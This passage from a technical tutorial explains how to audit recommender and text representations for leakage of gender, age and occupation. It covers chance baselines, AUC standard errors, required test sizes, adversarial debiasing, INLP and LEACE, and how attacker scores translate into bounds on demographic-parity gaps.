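| User's own | Occupation | 0.2202 | 0.1573 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Average of watched films | Age | 0.3725 | 0.3526 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Average of watched films | Occupation | 0.1747 | 0.1507 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

After filtering, occupation is more exposed than age on the rescaled scores, although age has the higher raw score (0.3576 against 0.1573). The age attacker correctly classified 432 of the 1,208 test users, while always guessing the largest bracket would get 419 right on average. That difference is smaller than one standard error, which is about 17 people. The occupation attacker correctly classified 190, compared with about 152 for calling everyone a student, a difference of 3.3 standard errors.

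Rescaling can also change how easy each attribute seems to infer in other studies. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) reports best accuracies on MovieLens of 0.764 for gender, 0.465 for age and 0.214 for occupation. After rescaling, the figures are 0.17, 0.18 and 0.10, so the attacks gained about as much over the baseline for age as for gender, even though raw accuracy was much higher for gender.

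A rescaled micro-F1 of 0 does not prove that the representation leaks nothing about the protected attribute. The attacker in the opening example has that score, but its AUC is 0.633, above the chance value of 0.5. For attributes with many classes, balanced accuracy or pairwise AUCs can reveal such leakage.

### Attackers that give everyone the same answer

Chen and colleagues also tested four versions of FMMRec, each with one component removed. On the averaged film vectors, the full method and three of these versions all have an age score of exactly 0.3526, or 426 of 1,208 people classified correctly. Attackers on four different models would be unlikely to get the same number right unless they all predicted the 25–34 bracket for everyone.

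The gender scores for these vectors fit this explanation. In three of the four models the AUC is 0.5000, as it would be if the attacker gave every user the same score. An attacker that ranked users at random would get an AUC that close to 0.5 only about 0.2% of the time.

If an attacker gives the same answer for every user, the vectors may contain no information about the attribute, or the attacker may have failed to learn. There is some reason to suspect the attacker here. In one of the versions with a constant age score, the occupation attacker scored 0.1689, well above the baseline of 0.126, so those vectors still contain information about occupation. Occupation correlates with age, since the categories include K-12 students and college students, so the same vectors probably contain at least a trace of information about age. Before recording a pass, an auditor whose attacker gives a constant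 answer should put all the vectors' entries on a common scale and retrain the attacker.

### Scores below the baseline

Wu and colleagues tested two recommenders on MovieLens, a standard matrix factorization model and a neural model that uses the network of links between users and films. Without fairness training, the attackers' F1 for age was 0.3821 on the first and 0.4215 on the second. With their method, FairGo, it fell to 0.3220 and 0.3140. Both results are below 0.347, the score from always guessing the largest age bracket. Wu and colleagues treat smaller values as fairer, but below this baseline a further drop is no longer a sign of less leakage, so the gap between 0.3220 and 0.3140 does not show which recommender leaks less about age.

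For occupation, the attacker scored 0.1332 on the first recommender before fairness training and 0.1130 after it. The score before training is less than one standard error above the baseline of 0.126. Because the attacker found hardly any leakage before training, the audit could not show that FairGo removed it.

In a more extreme case, Chen and colleagues gave more weight in training to defeating the discriminators on averaged film vectors, and the attacker's score for age fell from 0.3543 to 0.0455. They took this as a sign that the training had removed age. But picking one of the seven brackets at random would be right 14.3% of the time. Under-18s make up 3.7% of MovieLens users, so the attacker may have put almost everyone in that bracket.

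An attacker can also score below the baseline on data that contain information about age. Shafiloo, Kaedi and Pourmiri (2021), in *Predicting user demographics based on interest analysis*, predicted MovieLens users' age brackets from the genres and content of the films they had rated. Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, was right for 31% of users, while a neural network was right for 41% with the same data. An audit that used only naive Bayes would have missed the age information.

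The auditor can avoid scores well below the baseline by including an attacker that always predicts the largest class. If every trained attacker does worse than this one on the validation group, the auditor selects it and reports a score near the baseline. Readers can then see that the audit found no leakage, and they won't mistake a poor attacker's low score for evidence that the model is unusually fair.

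Attackers that predict age as a number need a baseline too. Escobedo and colleagues measured how far their attackers' predictions were from users' recorded ages, and counted a larger error as better removal of age information. On MovieLens, the average error rose from 8.7 years before removal to 10.3 years after. The attacker then did no better than always guessing the median age of 25, which would give an error of 10.0 years.

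### How far luck can move an AUC

Even if the vectors contain no information about gender, an attacker's AUC on a particular test group will rarely be exactly 0.5. The auditor can calculate how much it varies.

Let the test group have $n_1$ women and $n_0$ men, $n=n_1+n_0$ in all. Rank everyone by the attacker's score, from 1 for the lowest to $n$ for the highest, and let $R$ be the sum of the women's ranks. If all the women came last, $R$ would be $n_1(n_1+1)/2$. Each man whom a woman outranks adds one to the sum. The number of woman–man pairs in the right order is therefore $R-n_1(n_1+1)/2$, and dividing it by the number of pairs gives

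$$\text{AUC}=\frac{R-n_1(n_1+1)/2}{n_1n_0}.$$

If the scores have nothing to do with gender, the women's ranks are a random draw of $n_1$ numbers from 1 to $n$, without replacement. The numbers from 1 to $n$ have variance $(n^2-1)/12$, so the sum of the draw has variance

$$\text{Var}(R)=n_1\cdot\frac{n^2-1}{12}\cdot\frac{n-n_1}{n-1}=\frac{n_1n_0(n+1)}{12}.$$

Dividing by $(n_1n_0)^2$ and taking the square root gives the standard error of an AUC at chance:

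$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1n_0}}.$$

The formula assumes that no two people have the same score. With one woman and one man, the AUC is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its standard deviation is 0.5, which matches the formula. With 342 women and 866 men, the formula gives the 0.018 used earlier.

Wu and colleagues report a gender AUC of 0.5389 for Bose and Hamilton's method when it hides gender, age and occupation together. Li and colleagues report the same figure for one of their filtered models. It is 2.1 standard errors above chance, with a 95% interval from about 0.503 to 0.575. If the representations held no information about gender, an attacker would score at least this high in about 1.7% of tests. The result is therefore fairly good evidence of a small leak, even though it is close to 0.5.

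The same calculation shows that some rankings of fairness methods mean little. On users' own vectors, FMMRec and the three other methods in Chen and colleagues' comparison have gender AUCs between 0.5172 and 0.5431. The difference between two independent AUCs near chance has a standard error of about 0.026, which is about the same as the whole range. For age, the best and worst of the four methods are 12 test users apart.

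The standard error depends mostly on the smaller group. A fifth of MovieLens has about 44 users under 18 and 76 aged 56 or over. The AUC for telling these two groups apart has a standard error of 0.055, so an AUC of 0.59 could easily be due to chance.

The formula covers only the chance variation in who is in the test group, and training adds more variation. Escobedo and colleagues split the MovieLens users into five parts, then trained and audited a recommender five times, each time with a different part as the test group. Without fairness training, the attackers' balanced accuracy for gender averaged 69.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points across the five runs. With the paper's new method, it averaged 57.1%, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points.

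The choice of test users alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.6 points in both cases. Most of the variation after fairness training must therefore come from training the recommender or the attacker. A single run is enough to audit one finished model, but not to show that one fairness method works better than another.

### How many people a test needs

A score near 0.5 can also mean that the test was too small to detect a leak. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, calculate how large a test has to be. They study classifiers that detect gender, race, religion and age in the vectors of language models, but the calculation works for any attacker scored by AUC on held-out people.

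The auditor first sets a threshold that an attacker with nothing to find would pass only 5% of the time. That is 1.645 standard errors above 0.5. To pass it 80% of the time, an attacker's true AUC must be another 0.842 standard errors higher. The smallest leak that the test can reliably detect is therefore

$$\text{AUC}-0.5=(1.645+0.842)\times SE.$$

For two groups of equal size, the standard error is close to $1/\sqrt{3n}$. To detect an AUC of 0.55, the auditor needs

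$$n=\frac13\left(\frac{2.487}{0.05}\right)^2\approx 824$$

test users, 412 in each group. If only 28.3% are women, as in MovieLens, the number rises to about 1,016. The usual test group of 1,208 can reliably detect an AUC of 0.546. Detecting 0.52 would take about 6,350 test users, more than the whole dataset contains.

These are minimum figures, because the attacker must also learn the pattern from limited training data. Hai and Li tested their theory on artificial data in which only some examples carried a signal. The attackers detected the signal half the time only when the share of examples carrying it reached 2 to 2.5 times what the theory gives for an ideal attacker.

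Another problem is that cross-validation can raise the rate of false alarms. An auditor with few users may divide them into five parts, test on each part in turn with an attacker trained on the other four, and pool the results. The five attackers share training data, so their errors are related. When Hai and Li ran this procedure on pure noise, the AUC varied 1.17 to 1.31 times as much as the formula predicts, and a test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate had a rate of 7% to 11%. The rate was above 20% when they repeated the division with five random seeds and treated the results as independent.

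They fix this by multiplying the standard error by 1.4, which kept false alarms below 5%. If the AUC of 0.539 had come from pooled cross-validation, it would be only 1.5 of these larger standard errors above chance and would fail the test. If the AUC really varied 1.4 times as much, the number of test users needed would rise from 824 to about 1,615.

Testing many models and attributes also produces more false alarms. Hai and Li's uncorrected procedure falsely detected at least one leak in 83% to 95% of sets of 24 tests on noise. Using the larger standard error and dividing the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests lowered this rate to 3% or less in their main simulations.

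### When a few people are fully exposed

An AUC averages over everyone in the test group, so the same score can occur whether the vectors leak a little about each person or a great deal about a few.

Hai and Li derive a formula for data in which only a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples carry any sign of the attribute. Applied to a film site, suppose that the vectors of a fraction $\alpha$ of the women and the same fraction of the men reveal their gender completely, and that all the other vectors reveal nothing. The best attacker puts the exposed women at the top of its ranking, the exposed men at the bottom and everyone else in the middle. It orders a woman and a man correctly unless neither is exposed, in which case it has to guess. So

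$$\text{AUC}=1-\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}.$$

If 5% of users are exposed, the AUC is 0.549. An auditor might call that a minor leak, although an outsider could determine those users' gender with certainty.

Hai and Li found the same dilution in six language models. When every sentence mentioned the attribute, as in "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", their classifiers had AUCs of 1.000. When only 30% of the sentences mentioned it, the AUCs fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, below the ceiling of 0.755 that the formula gives for that share.

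To check for exposed individuals, the auditor can calculate precision for the attacker's most confident predictions. In the MovieLens test group, 5% of the women is 17 people. If the 17 users with the highest scores are all women, the AUC alone gives a misleading picture of the risk. This matters most for privacy, where harm to a few people counts even if the average harm is low.

### What to report

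An attacker's score should be reported with the chance baseline, an uncertainty interval and the smallest leak the test could reliably have detected. The table gives all four numbers for FMMRec's user vectors on MovieLens. The scores come from Chen and colleagues, and the other numbers are calculated from the group sizes and the formulas above.

| | Gender (AUC) | Age (micro-F1) | Occupation (micro-F1) |
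|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.522 | 0.358 | 0.157 |
| Baseline | 0.500 | 0.347 | 0.126 |
| 95% interval | 0.486–0.559 | 0.331–0.385 | 0.137–0.178 |
| Smallest score detectable with 80% power | 0.546 | 0.381 | 0.149 |

The baselines for age and occupation come from the whole dataset. An auditor with access to the test group should calculate them from that group instead, because the largest class's share of a random fifth of the users can easily be a percentage point higher or lower than its share of the whole dataset.

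Only the interval for occupation excludes its baseline. The results show no clear leakage of gender or age, but the test could easily have missed a small leak. An auditor who wants to claim that a model leaks little should therefore report the upper end of the interval. For gender, the data are compatible with an AUC as high as 0.559 for this attacker, and a stronger attacker might score higher.

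## Auditing a model that was trained to defeat attackers

Many fairness methods train a model against a discriminator that, like the attackers in an audit, learns to predict a protected attribute such as gender from the model's vectors. If attackers fail on the finished model, the training may have removed gender from the vectors, or it may only have rearranged them so that one kind of classifier can't predict gender while another kind still can.

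### How adversarial training works

Li and colleagues trained their filters with two losses, which are numbers that measure how badly a network is doing. The recommendation loss $L_{rec}$ is low when the model ranks the films a user watched above other films. The discriminator's loss $L_D$ is low when the discriminator predicts gender well. Training adjusts the discriminator to lower $L_D$, and adjusts the recommender and the filter to lower

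$$L = L_{rec} - \lambda L_D.$$

Because of the minus sign, the model does better when the discriminator does worse. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much recommendation quality the developers will give up to make the discriminator worse. Li and colleagues tried $\lambda$ values of 10, 20 and 50 on MovieLens. If $\lambda$ is extremely large, the filter can return the same vector for everyone, which hides gender along with everything else about a user.

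The two sides take turns:

1. Take a batch of users and films, filter the users' vectors and compute both losses.
2. Hold the discriminator fixed and adjust the recommender and the filter once to lower $L$.
3. Hold the recommender and the filter fixed and adjust the discriminator ten times to lower $L_D$.
4. Move on to the next batch.

The paper's pseudocode has a plus sign where the formula has a minus. A developer who copied it would train the filter to make gender easier to predict.

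### The theorem and its conditions

To argue that this procedure works, Li and colleagues borrow a theorem about generative adversarial networks. In these, a generator produces fake data, such as images, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real data. Here, the vectors of one gender take the place of the fake data and those of the other gender take the place of the real data. The theorem says that the two groups' vectors will end up with the same distribution if three conditions hold:

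1. The filter and the discriminator have enough capacity, meaning that they can represent whatever function the task requires.
2. The discriminator reaches its optimum each time, before the filter changes again.
3. Each change to the filter improves the objective while the discriminator stays fixed.

As in the earlier lower bound on leakage, the best possible discriminator has an average loss of $H(A \mid z) = H(A) - I(z;A)$. A filter that raises this loss must therefore lower the mutual information $I(z;A)$, and the loss is highest when the mutual information is zero. A real discriminator $q$ has the larger loss $H_q(A \mid z)$. The filter can raise that loss by removing information about gender or by putting it into a form that $q$ can't use.

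None of the conditions can be relied on in practice. A seven-layer network can't represent every function, and ten updates on one batch of users may not bring the discriminator to its optimum. A change to the filter that helps on one batch may do harm on the rest of the data, and training can fail altogether. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018) describes adversarial training as "hard to get right and often touchy" and warns that the wrong settings make it diverge quickly.

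The theorem also leaves out the recommendation loss. Against a perfect discriminator, the model would minimize $L_{rec} + \lambda I(z;A)$, up to a constant. It would therefore keep information about gender whenever doing so lowers the recommendation loss by more than $\lambda$ times the added leakage. So even if all three conditions held, some leakage could remain.

### A discriminator at chance and an attacker well above it

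In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested whether developers can treat a discriminator's failure during training as evidence that a protected attribute has been removed. They trained networks to turn a tweet into a vector and use it for a harmless task, either predicting whether the tweet had contained a happy or a sad emoji or predicting whether it had mentioned another user. The protected attributes were the author's race, gender and age, each with two groups of equal size, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

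In the experiment on emojis and race, the discriminator's accuracy was 49.0% after 50 passes through the training data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new attacker on its vectors, using the discriminator's architecture and the same 166,000 training tweets. The attacker's accuracy on the same 10,000 development tweets was 56.0%. The standard error for 10,000 independent tweets is half a percentage point, so chance does not explain the attacker's result.

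The discriminators ended up near 50% in all four experiments, but the attackers did not:

| Task | Attribute | Attacker, no adversarial training | Attacker, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emojis | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Since the attacker and the discriminator had the same architecture and data, the discriminator can't have been at its optimum, which violates the theorem's second condition. The discriminator probably fell short because the vectors kept changing while it trained, whereas the attacker trained on finished vectors.

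Elazar and Goldberg also checked whether training had removed the attributes only from the vectors of the tweets it used, as in the earlier example of Anna's vector. If so, attackers trained on 90% of those tweets should have failed on the other 10%. Instead, they classified between 58.1% and 64.3% correctly, so the attributes remained even in the vectors of the training tweets. In the experiment on emojis and race, the attacker reached 59.7% accuracy on 166,000 tweets that had not been used to train the network, compared with 56.0% on the development tweets. Rare words may explain part of the leak. The tweets that attackers consistently classified correctly contained rarer words, and training has few chances to adjust how the network handles a word that seldom appears.

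Using several discriminators helped, but not reliably. With two, the attacker's accuracy for race in the emoji experiment was 57.4%, slightly higher than with one. With five, it fell to 54.8%. With ten, the network could no longer learn the emoji task. Elazar and Goldberg also skewed the data, so that one race wrote 80% of the happy tweets and the other wrote 80% of the sad ones. On the skewed data, the attacker's accuracy was 60.6% with one discriminator, 70.8% with two and 58.6% with five.

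### Whether the attackers work on other people

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, questioned part of this result a year later in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019). They repeated the experiments on gender and age, training attackers on the original tweets and testing them first on tweets by authors left out of training, then on texts from other collections. The table gives the attackers' accuracy, where chance is again 50%.

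| Test texts | Gender, no adversarial training | Gender, after it | Age, no adversarial training | Age, after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New authors, same collection | 56.8% | 53.7% | 67.9% | 53.5% |
| Tweets by 100 other authors | 50.9% | 52.6% | – | – |
| Another set of tweets | 51.6% | 50.7% | – | – |
| Blogs | 50.9% | 50.0% | 50.6% | 55.1% |
| Hotel reviews | 50.4% | 49.3% | 51.0% | 50.3% |
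| Other social media | 50.3% | 48.3% | 50.3% | 50.2% |

On data from outside the original collection, the attackers mostly scored close to chance, even on networks with no adversarial training. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the attackers had learned patterns specific to one set of tweets. That collection has only 436 authors, so the 10,000 test tweets by new authors probably come from about 25 people. A few unusual writers could account for much of the remaining 3.5 points above chance.

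Barrett and colleagues go further and say that the detected biases would not affect the network's decisions on new samples, but their tests don't establish that. The tests show that a rule learned from one set of tweets fails on blogs and hotel reviews, but a new attacker trained on blogs might have found a different rule that works there. Barrett and colleagues also did not retest race, for which Elazar and Goldberg had the strongest evidence. That evidence is limited too, because the race labels were themselves predictions based partly on the words in the tweets.

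This criticism does not undermine the finding that vectors can still leak a protected attribute when the discriminator performs at chance, since that finding needs only one attacker that succeeds on the same data. But it does not show how far the leak extends to other people. To measure that, an auditor should train and test the attackers on people like those the live system will serve, and judge the size of the test by the number of people, not tweets.

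### Attackers built like the discriminators

Li and colleagues used attackers with the same structure as their discriminators. If such an attacker succeeds, as in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, the vectors do leak the protected attribute. The auditor learns much less from a failure, because the training favoured vectors on which such networks fail.

Suppose a filter trained against a linear discriminator produces the two-number vectors described earlier, in which only the combination of their signs reveals gender. A new linear attacker will fail however long it trains. A neural discriminator also misses some patterns, though they are harder to describe. The auditor should therefore include kinds of attacker not used in training and judge the model by the strongest attacker.

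Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, addressed the problem from the developer's side. When several discriminators differ only in their random seeds, they tend to learn the same clues. Han and colleagues therefore added a penalty for overlap between them:

$$L_{diff} = \lambda_{diff} \sum_{i \ne j} \lVert H_i^{\top} H_j \rVert_F^2.$$

$H_i$ is a table of the numbers that discriminator $i$ computes internally for a batch of tweets, with one row per tweet. The double bars denote the sum of the squares of all entries in the product. The penalty is zero when each column of one table is orthogonal to (roughly, uncorrelated with) each column of the other, so it pushes the discriminators to use different evidence of race.

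The test used tweets in two dialects, African American English and Standard American English, which served as labels for race. The training data linked dialect to sentiment, as in the skewed data above. The table gives averages over ten runs. The gap is the difference between the dialects in the true positive rate, the share of positive cases the model labels correctly. The last two columns show how often a linear attacker identified the dialect from the model's last hidden layer and from its output scores.

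| Training | Gap, in percentage points | Attacker on hidden layer | Attacker on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 31.8 | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| One discriminator | 13.0 | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Three discriminators | 12.0 | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Diverse discriminators | 8.4 | 84.5% | 61.1% |
| Iterative null-space projection | 25.1 | 66.6% | 66.2% |

Diverse discriminators cut the gap by almost three quarters, but an auditor who attacked only the hidden layer would have seen almost no improvement. Han and colleagues attribute the high leakage partly to a pretrained component of the network, which they left unchanged. The same auditor would also have ranked iterative null-space projection first by a wide margin, although that method reduced the gap least.

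### Removing what linear attackers can use

Iterative null-space projection needs no contest between networks. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced it as a way to edit the vectors of a finished model:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender. It gives each person the score $w \cdot z$, a weighted sum of the vector's entries.
2. Remove the part of every vector that affects this score: $z' = z - \dfrac{w \cdot z}{w \cdot w}\, w$. Now $w \cdot z' = 0$ for everyone, so the classifier is useless.
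3. Train a new linear classifier on the edited vectors and repeat, until no linear classifier does better than always naming the larger group.

Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds to vectors for English words, a third of them associated with men, a third with women and a third with neither. A linear attacker's accuracy at telling male words from female words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still got 85.0% right. A kernel classifier, another non-linear attacker, did no better than guessing, so an auditor who had used it as the only non-linear attacker would have missed the leak.

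Later methods need only one step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that removing the direction between the two groups' average vectors protects against linear attackers about as well as many rounds of projection. *LEACE* (2023) explains why by proving that linear classifiers can learn nothing about group membership from the representations if and only if every group has the same average vector.

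One half of the proof is short. Let $s(z)$ be any linear score and $\ell$ any convex loss, such as the cross-entropy that logistic regression minimizes. For each group $a$, Jensen's inequality gives

$$E[\ell(s(z),a) \mid A=a] \ \ge\ \ell\big(E[s(z) \mid A=a],\,a\big) = \ell(s(\mu),a).$$

The last step holds because both groups have the same average vector $\mu$, and so the same average score. The right-hand side is the loss from giving everyone the score $s(\mu)$, so no linear classifier can beat a constant answer.

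LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible. For two groups, its formula comes to

$$z' = z - \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the groups' average vectors, $\mu$ is the overall average and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together. Both groups' averages move to $\mu$.

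This guarantee does not cover every attacker. The two-number vectors in the example above already have the same average, (0, 0), for women and men, so LEACE would leave them unchanged. An attacker that multiplies the two numbers would still identify everyone's gender.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the guarantee doesn't cover AUC either. Suppose each vector is a single number, which is 0 for every man, 1 for two thirds of the women and −2 for the remaining third. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression finds nothing. Yet used as a score, the number ranks a random woman above a random man two thirds of the time, an AUC of 0.67. An auditor who trains only logistic regression would miss this leak, even though a linear score can reveal it.

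Leakage can also remain within subgroups. Women's scores might be higher than men's among nurses and lower among surgeons, so the differences cancel out overall. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained each classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession when they applied their method to biographies. An auditor can test for such leakage by running the attackers within each profession.

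Even when linear attackers fail, the fairness of the model's decisions can vary. *LEACE* removed gender from vectors of biographies, and logistic regression could no longer recover it. The gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognized their true profession, combined over all professions, fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the same edited vectors raised the gap to 0.158. The attackers' score was the same in both cases because retraining the classifier did not change the vectors.

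Extending the guarantee to all attackers may be impossible in general. *LEACE* notes that a vector could contain gender in encrypted form, which no attacker could decode in a reasonable time. The paper conjectures that reliably removing an attribute from such vectors without damaging them requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

### Stronger attackers against published methods

In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) tested eight published methods on six datasets, including census, credit and criminal justice records. They varied how heavily each method weighted fairness during training. For the audit, they used automated machine learning, software that tries many kinds of classifiers and settings and keeps the best. They ran about 110,000 such searches.

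Four of the methods add randomness to the vectors or round their entries to a few possible values. Attackers scored close to chance on these when fairness had a high weight. The other four, including an adversarially trained classifier, do neither, and attackers stayed well above chance on them at many or all settings. On COMPAS, a dataset about predicting reoffending, the adversarial classifier made fair decisions at high fairness weights, but attackers could still recover ethnicity from its vectors.

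Cerrato and colleagues explain the split with a theorem. If a layer always maps different inputs to different outputs, it loses no information, because the input can in principle be recovered from the output. So $I(z;A) = I(x;A)$, where $x$ is the original data. They argue that this applies to exact networks whose activation functions (the non-linear step in each layer) never give the same output for two different inputs.

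That argument also requires the layer's weights to map different people to different outputs. If $x$ consists of gender and income, a layer that gives gender a weight of zero removes it completely. The theorem therefore describes what happens to information in a typical network but doesn't prove that removal is impossible. It concerns an ideal attacker, not one that learns from a limited dataset.

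The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. A version of the adversarial classifier with an activation function that the theorem doesn't cover also leaked, so the theorem can't be the whole explanation. However, Cerrato and colleagues chose each method's settings to predict the main outcome well, with the weight on fairness at zero. Tuning the settings to remove the protected attribute might have reduced the leakage.

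### Alternatives to adversarial training

Several newer methods replace the discriminator with a direct measure of how much the groups' vectors differ, such as the Wasserstein distance. For equally large groups of women and men, this is the average difference between the two vectors in each woman-man pair, with the pairs chosen to make that average as small as possible. If each person has a single number instead of a longer vector, pairing women and men by rank gives the smallest average. Feng and colleagues' RAID, mentioned earlier as a study of privacy attacks, uses this distance to move all groups' vectors towards a common distribution.

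A distance of zero means the groups have the same distribution, but a small distance doesn't mean low leakage. If every man's number is 0 and every woman's is 0.001, the distance is 0.001, yet an attacker can reach an AUC of 1.0. Auditors therefore can't accept the distance in place of an attacker's score. Putting the entries on a common scale, as advised earlier, keeps attackers from missing such small differences.

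Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, used a measure called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. It compares all pairs of people and asks whether pairs of the same gender have more similar vectors than other pairs:

$$\text{HSIC} = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\text{trace}(KHLH).$$

$K$ contains the similarity of each pair's vectors, $L$ contains the similarity of their attributes, and $H$ subtracts the averages. With a suitable measure of similarity and unlimited data, the criterion is zero only if the vectors are independent of gender. Obliviator trains a series of small networks to reduce the criterion step by step while keeping the information needed for the main task.

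Akbari and colleagues trained several kinds of non-linear attacker and reported the highest accuracy any of them reached. On three datasets, using vectors from BERT, a language model that they had further trained for each task, attackers scored 12 to 14 percentage points above chance after the best earlier method and about chance after Obliviator. However, Akbari and colleagues continued the removal until their attackers' accuracy was close to chance. Because that accuracy helped determine when to stop, the attackers had some of the role of a discriminator. An outside auditor should repeat the test with new attackers of other kinds.

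Researchers have not settled on a method that makes such tests unnecessary. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), which edits vectors so that the groups' distributions match, calls removing non-linear information largely an open problem. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) finds that earlier non-linear methods offer only limited guarantees of complete removal. *KINDER* (2026) seeks to define removal by the vectors themselves instead of by the failure of chosen attackers. It also notes that most studies remove one attribute at a time, so their results may not hold for a model that must hide gender, age and ethnicity together.

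## What an attacker score says about group fairness

Group fairness is about a model's decisions, so an attacker score, which is computed from the model's vectors, doesn't measure it directly. For demographic parity, a short formula converts the score into the largest gap between groups that any decision based on those vectors could produce. The gap in the model's own decisions may be much smaller.

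### From attacker to decision rule

Any yes-or-no rule computed from a vector $z$ gives a yes to some set $E$ of possible vectors and a no to the rest. Let $P_1(E)$ be the share of women whose vectors lie in $E$, and $P_0(E)$ the share of men. The rule's demographic parity gap is $|P_1(E)-P_0(E)|$, and the largest gap that any rule can produce is

$$J=\max_E\,|P_1(E)-P_0(E)|.$$

$J$ is the total variation distance between the distributions of women's and men's vectors. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if the two groups have no vectors in common.

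An attacker is also a yes-or-no rule. If it labels everyone in $E$ a woman, it is right about a share $P_1(E)$ of the women and $1-P_0(E)$ of the men. Its balanced accuracy is therefore

$$\text{BA}=\frac{P_1(E)+1-P_0(E)}{2}=\frac12+\frac{P_1(E)-P_0(E)}{2},$$

so the gap is $2\,\text{BA}-1$. The best possible attacker, with balanced accuracy $b$, has the largest gap, so $J=2b-1$. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, proved that this limit holds for every decision made from the vectors and that the best attacker reaches it.

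An attacker with a balanced accuracy of 0.60 is thus also a decision rule with a gap of 0.20. For example, a bank that approved exactly the applicants the attacker labelled as women might approve 60% of women and 40% of men. The attacker in the earlier MovieLens example had a balanced accuracy of 0.633. If a site recommended *Titanic* to exactly the users the attacker labelled as women, the gap would be about 27 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 21 to 32.

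This conversion does not work for micro-F1. That attacker has the same micro-F1 as one that predicts "man" for everyone, which has a gap of zero. With more than two groups, the formula applies to each pair separately.

### What success and failure prove

A successful attacker proves that an unfair decision rule exists, but the deployed model may use a different rule. Suppose a bank's model represents each applicant as a vector of two numbers, income and gender, and its final layer gives gender a weight of zero. An attacker can identify everyone's gender from the vectors, so $J$ is 1. Yet if men and women have the same distribution of incomes, the bank approves them at the same rate.

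A failed attacker proves even less, because a stronger attacker might succeed. Testing the vectors with a single ordinary classifier has the same weakness, because another classifier might have a larger gap between groups. In *FARE*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022) trained a small neural network on vectors representing patients, and its decisions had a gap of 26.2 percentage points between age groups. They then trained 24 other classifiers on the same vectors, half for accuracy and half to be as unfair as possible. Even some of those trained only for accuracy had larger gaps than the network.

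### Converting an AUC

Most audits report AUC rather than balanced accuracy. AUC depends on every threshold at which an attacker could start to answer "woman", while $J$ depends only on the best one, so AUC only bounds $J$.

For each threshold, let $x$ be the share of men above it and $t$ the share of women above it. The AUC is the area under the curve of $t$ against $x$. No threshold can produce a gap larger than $J$, so the curve stays below the line $t=x+J$. That line cuts a triangle with two sides of length $1-J$ from the corner of the unit square, so the AUC is at most $1-(1-J)^2/2$. Solving for $J$ gives

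$$J\ \ge\ 1-\sqrt{2(1-\text{AUC})}.$$

This lower limit holds for any attacker. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) uses the same expression for the AUC of the best possible detector of machine-written text. In general, the expression is an upper bound on the AUC, and even the best attacker may not reach it. The best attacker does reach it in the earlier example where the vectors expose a few users completely and reveal nothing about the rest.

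The upper limit on $J$ holds only for an optimal attacker. The ROC curve of an optimal attacker never bends upwards, and it passes through a point where the gap is $J$. The area under it is therefore at least the area under the two straight lines joining this point to the corners, which is $(1+J)/2$, so $J\le 2\,\text{AUC}-1$. For any other attacker, the AUC gives no such limit. In the earlier example where only the combination of two signs reveals gender, a linear attacker has an AUC of 0.5 although $J$ is 1.

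The table applies both limits to gender scores that Li and colleagues reported for their separate filters.

| Vectors | AUC | $J$ is at least | $J$ is at most, if the attacker is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMF, unfiltered | 0.770 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| PMF, filtered | 0.539 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| DMF, unfiltered | 0.705 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| DMF, filtered | 0.607 | 0.11 | 0.21 |

If the attacker with the AUC of 0.539 were optimal, a system that chose films using only the vectors could not recommend any film to men and women at rates more than 8 percentage points apart. These limits ignore sampling error. The 95% interval for that AUC was 0.503 to 0.575, which widens the range for $J$ from 0.04–0.08 to 0.003–0.15.

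An auditor who has the attacker's individual scores can skip the conversion, choose a threshold on the validation data and measure the gap on the test data. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) develops lower bounds on $J$ that work with any fixed classifier and hold with a chosen probability.

### Small gaps and large ratios

Even a reliable upper limit on $J$ allows large relative differences when a decision is rare. If a job site shows an advertisement to 6% of men and 1% of women, the gap is 5 percentage points, but men see it six times as often. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission advocates an 80% rule, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of any other group's.

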